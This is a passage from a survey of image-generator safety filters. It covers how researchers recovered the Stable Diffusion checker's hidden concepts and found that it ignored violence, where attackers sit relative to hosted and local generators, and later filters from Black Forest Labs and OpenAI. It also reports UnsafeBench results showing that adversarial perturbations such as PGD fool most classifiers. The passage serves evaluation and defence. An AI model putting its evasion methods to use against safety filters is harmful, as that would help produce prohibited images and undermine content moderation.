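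Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, list the checker's thresholds, which run from 0.18 to 0.22. A cosine of 0.20 means an angle of about 78 degrees, so even a blocked picture can be nearly at right angles to the concept it matches. Such low values are normal for CLIP, because its training only requires the right caption to be closer than the wrong ones. But they leave the checker little room for error. The special care adjustment widens the angle within which a picture is blocked by only about 0.6 degrees.

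The code calculates 17 scores but returns only the picture and a true/false flag. It also logs a warning with advice to try again using a different prompt or seed. This advice is useful after a false alarm, but a social media site that counts violations would be unlikely to give it.

### Recovering the hidden concepts

The developers published the vectors but not the phrases behind them. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert wrote a note for Stable Diffusion's documentation explaining that the omission was intentional and would make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. One reader asked for at least a broad hint of what the filter detected besides nudity.

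Rando and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, recovered the phrases much as one might recover a weak password from its hash. They ran common English words, offensive terms and names of body parts through the same public CLIP text network and compared the results with the hidden vectors. A cosine similarity of 1 meant they had found the phrase. The computation took about a minute on one graphics card.

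They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, along with two of the three special care phrases. Somebody then told them about a list in an obscure repository of the open-data group LAION, which confirmed the exact matches and corrected the guesses. One important correction was to a concept for which their best guess had been "naked person", with a cosine similarity of 0.93. The real phrase referred to a child.

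All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, including "nude", "sexual", "nsfw" and "uncensored". Rando and colleagues confirmed that the checker let through violence and gore. The special care phrases all describe children, but a match only lowers the thresholds for the sexual concepts, so violent pictures of children passed too. The checker also didn't restrict realistic pictures of real people.

These gaps are in what the checker was built to detect. The attack success rate used for moderation services would not measure them, because it counts only images that were flagged before the attack, and this checker would not have flagged a violent picture at all. Making it more resistant to noise would not have helped. Google's SafeSearch had included a violence category since 2016, so there was a precedent for covering violence.

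Some sexual pictures also got past the checker. The researchers attributed this to its use of a single vector for the whole picture, and suggested dividing each picture into parts and checking each part separately. Malèna, the detector for altered advertisements, had done something similar in 2018 by examining each person in a picture.

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 versions. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP's vectors for the pictures of Trump happened to be close to its vector for "nsfw". Boykis (2022) had a similar result with a prompt about dolphins. Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, considered the checker unsuitable for research on editing images because of its high false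 positive rate, but suitable for warning users.

### Was there any point in hiding the list?

Rando and colleagues objected to the secrecy even more than to the gaps. A developer who built an app on Stable Diffusion had no easy way to learn that it needed a separate filter for violence. The checker's documentation was little help. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* from CompVis, the Munich research group that helped create Stable Diffusion, has "More information needed" under training data, testing and most other headings. Haste may partly explain this, since the developers had added the checker only three days before the public release.

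The researchers cited an old principle of computer security, that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. They also warned that someone could use hidden concepts for censorship, since users can't tell what an unlabelled vector blocks. They recommended public documentation, a regularly updated list of known failures and a contact for reporting new ones.

The developers acknowledged that the checker was far from perfect. They told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the phrases to spare users from explicit language, whereas Stable Diffusion's documentation gives a different reason. The developers' reason is the better one, because hiding the list did very little to prevent misuse. Anyone who had the vectors also had the code and could switch the checker off.

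Secrecy is more useful to a company that runs the generator on its own computers, because outsiders have no stored vectors to compare guesses with and must send a query for every test. But even such a company can publish the categories it checks without revealing its thresholds, as Google and Amazon do for their moderation services.

### What the attacker controls

The older attacks assume that the attacker can edit a picture before it reaches the classifier. With an image generator, that depends on who runs the generator and whether it accepts pictures as input.

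| Position | What the person controls | What the check reveals | Older attacks that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading a picture to a site | Every pixel | Pass or block, or scores through a vendor account | All |
| Typing prompts into a hosted generator | The prompt, sometimes the seed | The picture, or a refusal | None directly |
| Running the model locally | Everything, including the checker | Everything | None needed |
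| Giving a hosted generator a picture to edit | The prompt and the original picture | The edited picture, or a refusal | All against the input check, few against the output check |

A user who only types prompts can't add specks or invert the colours before the check, because the picture doesn't exist until the provider's computer makes it. Estimating a gradient is impractical, because changing one word of a prompt can redraw the whole scene and a refusal comes without a score. The user also has nowhere to submit a perturbation computed on a substitute model.

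Such a user can still try many prompts and see which ones work. Debenedetti and colleagues' distinction between ordinary and flagged queries matters a great deal here, because the company that hosts the generator and enforces the rules receives every prompt and can link it to an account. Spammers on Tieba, by contrast, could prepare a thousand variants in private.

Somebody who runs the model locally can disable the checker, so they don't need an adversarial example. The checker can still protect people from seeing explicit pictures by accident, but it can't stop anyone who wants to make them. Anyone who posts such a picture on a social media site still has to get past the site's own moderation, and can try the noise, stickers and computed perturbations of earlier years. An open generator without a checker therefore shifts some of the moderation work to the sites where people post its pictures.

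Image-to-image generation, which edits an existing picture, falls between these cases. In the original method, the software adds noise to the uploaded picture and then removes the noise according to the prompt. A strength setting determines how much of the original remains. If the provider checks the upload, the user is in the same position as anyone who submits a picture to a moderation service.

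The output check is harder to attack by altering pixels in the input image, because the perturbation has to survive the redrawing. Faint perturbations probably disappear at high strength, when the software adds much heavier noise and then generates new detail. At low strength, more of the original image remains, so more of the perturbation might too. Larger features, such as a sticker or a tilted body, are more likely to carry over unless the prompt or the model removes them.

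Editing also creates a risk that checking only the uploaded image can't detect. A clothed portrait is harmless by itself, but a user can ask the generator to undress the person. The provider therefore has to consider the image and the prompt together.

### What open models use instead

Rando and colleagues had argued that removing sexual content from the training data would probably work much better than any output filter. Stability AI did this for its next version, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, pointed out to critics that users could still fine-tune the model on sexual images, so this measure was not permanent either.

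The standard software meanwhile stopped including the original checker. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik asked how to add it to version 2.1. A reply in another thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, confirms that Hugging Face's software for the 2023 model SDXL also omits it. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) gave harmful prompts to ten popular Stable Diffusion models and found no refusals or other safety measures.

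Black Forest Labs was founded by researchers who had worked on Stable Diffusion. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company removed pornography and known child abuse images from the training data, then trained the model further to suppress certain concepts. The download includes input and output filters. The licence requires anyone who uses the model to run filters or review pictures by hand, and the company may carry out random checks on known deployers. Stability AI's 2022 licence had left users responsible for ethical and legal use.

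*Capable, Open, and Safe* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) reports tests by an outside firm, Cinder, with about 3,800 prompts, some of which included pictures to edit. The testers tried to obtain child abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people, and human reviewers judged the results. The extra training reduced violations by 77% to 98%, and the finished models produced less than a tenth as many as other popular open models. The published comparison is relative to the worst model tested, so it doesn't show how often attempts succeeded.

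The company acknowledges that the tests also didn't measure how easily someone could undo the safeguards by retraining the model. The filter requirement doesn't cover two of the smaller models, because the company released them under Apache 2.0, a general software licence without that condition.

### Several checks on hosted generators

Stability AI's hosted service now checks prompts, uploads and generated images. In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, the company says it uses text filters and its own classifier for sexual images, and compares uploads with a database of known child abuse images. Human moderators review flagged material and a sample of what the filters passed.

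OpenAI has moved furthest from the design of Stable Diffusion's 2022 checker, which compared a picture with 17 fixed phrases. OpenAI uses a model trained to reason about its content policies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a check on the prompt before generation and a second model that examines both the input and the finished picture. OpenAI's *Sora 2* describes a similar output check for video, in case someone gets around the prompt checks.

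In April 2026, OpenAI tested the image system with prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. It ran the generator in its standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, which plans the picture first and tends to turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
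| Share of these caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by the image or prompt check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

Thinking mode produced far fewer prohibited pictures, but the checks missed a larger share of them, perhaps because the blatant ones were already gone. The two effects almost cancel out, so in both modes slightly under 0.9% of all the pictures broke the rules and passed both checks. An automated grader used the consensus of ten judgements to decide which pictures broke the rules, so any violation it missed counts as safe.

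For the next version, OpenAI added a joint analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts to catch malicious edits. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% of adversarial prompts led to a prohibited picture that the user would have seen with the first of two models, and 1.41% with the second. The rates were 0.52% and 1.04% for sexual content, and 2.86% and 3.27% for violent or nonviolent wrongdoing. None of these rates differed significantly from those for version 2.0. Version 2.0 scored 1.64% overall in this test, almost twice its April figure, so the results in the two documents are not directly comparable.

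OpenAI stresses that these rates don't apply to ordinary use, where few people ask for prohibited pictures. But *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by November 2026 people were making 4 billion pictures a week with the company's products. If one in a million were a prohibited picture that passed every check, that would be 4,000 a week. Neither system card reports separate results for uploads altered with noise or a computed perturbation, although the older attacks apply most directly to the input check.

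Documentation has improved since 2022. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images, with sections on its training data, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* calls on all makers of such classifiers to publish such information, including how well their models perform on photographs and on AI-generated pictures.

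## Image safety classifiers compared on photographs and generated images

Developers often check generated images with classifiers trained on photographs. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such classifiers work equally well on both. It ran eight models on about 10,000 images, half from web pages and half made by AI, and then measured how easily adversarial perturbations fooled them. The preprint came out in May 2024, so even the strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4V, dates from 2023.

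### Collecting and labelling the images

The researchers took 11 categories of unsafe image from the content policy of DALL·E, an early OpenAI image generator. Some are unusual for a safety filter. For example, a picture of a ballot box or a vaccination can count as unsafe under the policy's definitions of political and health content.

They turned the definitions into search terms, had a language model suggest more, and checked the results by hand. They then used the final 158 terms to search two collections, LAION-5B and Lexica. LAION-5B holds 5.85 billion captioned images from web pages, including posters and cartoons as well as photographs. Lexica is a gallery of more than five million AI-generated images, mostly made with Stable Diffusion.

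Two researchers independently labelled each image safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third voted when they disagreed. The researchers discarded 13% of the web images and 29% of the generated ones as unusable. That left 5,060 web images, 36% of them unsafe, and 5,086 generated images, 44% of them unsafe. The safe images came from the same searches as the unsafe ones, so many closely resemble unsafe images, which makes the test harder than classifying ordinary traffic.

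### Eight classifiers and one score

One of the five conventional classifiers, the Stable Diffusion safety checker, compares a picture's CLIP vector with stored concepts. NudeNet and LAION's NSFW_Detector were trained on real pornographic pictures. Q16 was trained on photographs that people had rated as morally positive or negative, and it doesn't cover sexual content. MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images.

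The other three, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, are vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. The researchers asked each model about every image in three ways and took the majority answer. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when they asked only whether an image was safe, and up to 0.71 when they included the definitions. GPT-4V cost about 20 dollars per 1,000 images, about 13 times Google's 2019 fee for SafeSearch.

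The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The score also depends on the share of images that are unsafe. A classifier that flagged every image would score 0.53 on the web images and 0.61 on the generated ones, so small differences in score between the two sets mean little.

### Scores by classifier and category

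Seven of the eight models cover sexual content.

| Classifier, on sexual content | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

All seven classifiers judged the same images, and some scored higher on the generated ones, so generated images weren't simply harder to classify. Training probably explains part of the pattern. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector did worse on generated images, and MultiHeaded did better. But LLaVA's score rose even more than MultiHeaded's without special training on unsafe generated images, and the Stable Diffusion checker did worse on generated images even though it was built to inspect them.

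The next table gives scores for the other ten categories, first on web images and then on generated images. NSFW_Detector also covers harassment, where its score fell from 0.52 to 0.26.

| Category | Q16 | MultiHeaded | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.64 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.18 | 0.56 / 0.25 |
| Harassment | 0.52 / 0.42 | – | 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.39 / 0.33 | 0.71 / 0.64 |
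| Violence | 0.69 / 0.61 | 0.25 / 0.53 | 0.41 / 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Self-harm | 0.42 / 0.52 | 0.00 / – | 0.45 / 0.66 | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
| Shocking | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.83 | 0.47 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.88 |
| Illegal activity | 0.68 / 0.50 | – | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.70 |
| Deception | 0.76 / 0.38 | – | 0.38 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.42 |
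| Political | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.21 / 0.74 | 0.12 / 0.34 | 0.44 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.91 |
| Health | 0.14 / 0.62 | – | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.38 / 0.66 | 0.41 / 0.62 |
| Spam | – | – | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.17 |

Every model scored lower on generated images than on photographs for hate and deception, and higher for self-harm, shocking, political and health content wherever both scores were available. MultiHeaded did worse on generated hate images even though it had trained only on generated images. The two searches probably found different mixtures of pictures, with different shares of unsafe ones, and the paper doesn't give those shares by category. Across all categories, GPT-4V scored 0.71 on both kinds of image.

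The best models also did poorly on hateful images. Across photographs and generated images combined, Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. Both models missed some tattooed swastikas and a well-known antisemitic cartoon.

### Oil paintings and grids

Qu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to distribution shift, meaning that the images a model judges differ systematically from those it was trained on. When they plotted the images' CLIP vectors, the web and generated images formed separate groups. The generated images were also slightly noisier and varied more in brightness. Their entropy, which measures how evenly an image uses the available pixel values, was about 7.1 out of a maximum of 8, compared with 5.5 for the web images.

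The researchers then grouped the misclassified pictures by similarity. The classifiers often passed generated pictures of explicit nudity in a painterly style, though they rarely passed realistic nudity from the web. They also made many mistakes on files that contained a grid of four or nine small pictures.

To test these two features, the researchers took 40 sexual or violent web images that the relevant classifiers had judged correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each image into an oil painting at six strengths, and also arranged it in grids of up to 4 × 4. After they discarded sets in which the content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variants remained. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the painting effect got stronger and as the grids got finer.

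This supports the explanation, but the test was small. The classifiers had also been right about every original, so their accuracy could not have risen. A grid also shrinks each picture. If a classifier reduces its input to 224 × 224 pixels, each picture in a 4 × 4 grid is 56 pixels wide.

Neither feature is unique to AI-generated images, since a scan of a real oil painting could cause the same trouble and a photorealistic generated picture has neither feature. The researchers acknowledge that most of their generated images came from one generator, so classifiers might do better on images from newer generators that look more like photographs.

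### Perturbations too faint to see

The researchers also deliberately altered three samples of 500 images for each classifier, all drawn from images it had judged correctly. They added either faint Gaussian noise or a perturbation computed from the classifier's own gradients using FGSM, PGD or DeepFool. FGSM takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and PGD takes up to 100 smaller steps. DeepFool treats the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe" as flat and searches for the smallest change that crosses it.

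No colour value could change by more than 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. The PSNR is therefore at least 40 decibels, and the change is practically invisible. Gaussian noise this faint had almost no effect on the conventional classifiers, but that is little evidence of how they would respond to the much heavier noise in the earlier studies.

The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier still judged correctly, with web images first and generated images second.

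| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 50 / 31 | 0 / 0 | 17 / 12 |
| MultiHeaded | 71 / 47 | 0 / 0 | 32 / 16 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 60 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 7 |
| NSFW_Detector | 60 / 45 | 0 / 0 | 42 / 33 |
| NudeNet | 11 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 8 |
| LLaVA | 78 / 65 | 71 / 59 | 46 / 47 |
| InstructBLIP | 62 / 65 | 47 / 57 | 16 / 32 |

PGD fooled all five conventional classifiers on nearly every image, while the two larger models classified about half or more correctly. Large pretrained models are more robust, as Qu and colleagues conclude, but an attacker can choose whichever method works best, and InstructBLIP classified only 16% of the web images correctly under DeepFool. PGD is normally at least as strong as DeepFool, so its weaker results here suggest that the researchers' version was poorly suited to models that answer in words. A better attack might narrow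 the gap between these models and the conventional classifiers. The test excluded GPT-4V because outsiders can't compute its gradients.

Six of the seven models did worse on generated images than on photographs, averaged over all four kinds of alteration. The researchers found that classifiers tended to be less confident about generated images, so a smaller alteration could change the classification. Unfamiliarity with generated images can't be the only reason, because MultiHeaded, which was trained on them, had the largest drop, from 51% to 41%.

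### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues then built their own classifier, PerspectiveVision, by training LLaVA further on 80% of the UnsafeBench images. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original network unchanged. Each training prompt listed the forbidden categories. In some copies of the prompts, the researchers removed an unsafe image's category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to follow the list. A site could then ban violence but allow political pictures.

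They tested it on the remaining UnsafeBench images and five outside collections. Among the outside collections, only MultiHeaded's contains generated pictures. The linear probe in the table is a much simpler alternative, a small network on top of CLIP that they trained on the same images.

| Classifier | UnsafeBench test images | MultiHeaded's collection | All generated images | All six collections |
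|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.675 | 0.790 | 0.836 |
| Linear probe | 0.859 | 0.654 | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| GPT-4V | 0.717 | 0.577 | 0.665 | 0.830 |
| Q16 and MultiHeaded together | 0.635 | 0.713 | 0.680 | 0.823 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.515 | 0.522 | 0.540 | 0.689 |
| Microsoft's filter | 0.475 | 0.539 | 0.480 | 0.745 |

PerspectiveVision's lead over GPT-4V is substantial on generated images but tiny across all six collections. Part of the lead must come from learning the labellers' rules, which the other models were given only in a prompt or not at all. Google's and Microsoft's services score lower on UnsafeBench than a classifier that flagged every image, which would get about 0.57. These services aren't designed to detect most of the 11 categories, so their low scores mainly reflect what the vendors chose to cover.

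The extra training also made LLaVA much harder to fool, although the researchers don't mention any perturbed images in the training data. Under PGD attacks, PerspectiveVision still correctly classified 93% of the UnsafeBench images and 89% of the MultiHeaded images. The researchers did not test the heavier noise, stickers or tilting that advertisers use.

### Google's second set of labels

Alecci and colleagues warn that UnsafeBench may contain "mislabeled" images, citing Google's work on ShieldGemma 2, an open classifier. They therefore relied on each service's own verdicts instead of the labels. However, Google reports something closer to a disagreement about rules than to labeling errors.

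In *ShieldGemma 2*, Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) relabelled UnsafeBench test images under Google's own policies and kept 603 of them. The number of unsafe images fell sharply. UnsafeBench counts nudity and suggestive poses as sexual content, while Google's policy forbids only explicit or graphic material. Google's violence policy likewise covers only shocking or gratuitous scenes. An image can therefore be correctly labelled unsafe under one policy and safe under the other.

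Relabelling images can greatly lower a classifier's score even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose 40 of 100 images are unsafe, and a classifier flags 36 of them and six safe ones, for an F1 of 0.88. If a narrower policy leaves only ten unsafe images, nine of which the classifier had flagged, its F1 drops to 0.35.

Google's team compared ShieldGemma 2 with three other models, including LlavaGuard. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues had trained LlavaGuard on photographs from a research collection and web searches (*LlavaGuard*, 2024). Because so few violent or dangerous images remained, the team's main comparison for those two categories uses the share of harmless images each model passed instead of F1.

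| Model, on the relabelled images | Sexual content, F1 | Violence, harmless images passed | Danger, harmless images passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.64 | 96% | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 63% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.50 | 57% | 94% |
| LlavaGuard with Google's policy | 0.42 | 40% | 69% |
| LlavaGuard with its own policy | 0.38 | 13% | 27% |

ShieldGemma 2 also caught all the dangerous images that remained, while GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 caught 80%. LlavaGuard's own policy is stricter, so many of its "false alarms" are images it was supposed to flag. Zeng and colleagues didn't rerun the eight models from the original study or separate web images from generated ones. The relabelling therefore casts doubt on the absolute scores in *UnsafeBench* but doesn't show whether the gap between web and generated images would shrink.

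### Newer classifiers on generated images

ShieldGemma 2 was trained on about 10,000 generated images for each of three policies and 120,000 images from the web. On Google's own generated test images, it scored 0.89 for sexual content, 0.94 for danger and 0.85 for violence. The same software made the test images and the generated training images, which probably helped. The team also trained it on "adversarial" images, which were unaltered borderline pictures made from prompts that had confused an earlier model. Leaving them out lowered the score by about 0.02 for danger and 0.03 for violence.

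Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on 11,000 Stable Diffusion pictures, and it flagged 20% of them. People agreed with 88% of its safety ratings, but that figure covers both photographs and generated images, and the people had already seen the ratings they were judging. The researchers say LlavaGuard would benefit from more synthetic training data.

Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, takes a yes-or-no question along with the image, so a site can write its own rules. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report that the model averaged an F1 of 0.84 over three image collections, against 0.78 for the next best model. Shieldstral scored highest on UnsafeBench, but they don't report results for web and generated images separately either. LlavaGuard scored highest only on its own test set.

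These classifiers did much worse on pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected generated diagrams, forged records and similar pictures that could guide dangerous acts or support fraud. They tested the classifiers on 500 pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same types.

| Classifier | Harmful images caught | False alarms |
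|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate, so its verdicts were almost no use here. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of the harmful images when it was also given the prompt, which a generator's output checker can have but a site that receives only the finished image can't. GPT-5.4 caught 63% with a general safety policy and 91% with a set of questions that Zhu and colleagues designed around the five kinds of harm in their collection.

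Classifiers also missed harmful images of a more conventional kind. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had people rate 1,500 images from five open generators and compared the ratings with the results from ShieldGemma, OpenAI and Amazon. The three classifiers were usually right when they flagged an image but missed many harmful ones. The main analysis counts even mildly harmful images as unsafe, which increases the number of misses.

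### Separating unfamiliar images from altered ones

Neither of the last two studies altered its images, so the misses are not successful attacks. The misses also don't prove that generated images are harder to judge, because neither study tested the classifiers on comparable photographs. A classifier might miss a forged bank statement because the image is generated, or because the classifier was never trained to look for forged bank statements.

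The effect of deliberate alteration is easier to isolate because the unaltered image provides the comparison. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites Meta's own test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, in which the model misclassified 21% of harmful content before alteration and 70% after PGD had changed the images by up to 8 levels. If the model still missed everything it had missed before, the attack caused it to miss another 49% of the harmful content, which is 62% of the 79% it had originally classified correctly.

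Perturbations can also cause false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the same model flagged none of the harmless test images before an attack. After an attack with the same limit of 8 levels, it flagged about 64% of them when users asked ordinary questions about the pictures. An attacker could use this to get harmless pictures blocked.

Researchers know much less about how simple edits affect the open classifiers. Alecci and colleagues left LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 out of their 2026 tests of noise, blur and negatives, partly because testers have to run these models on suitable hardware.
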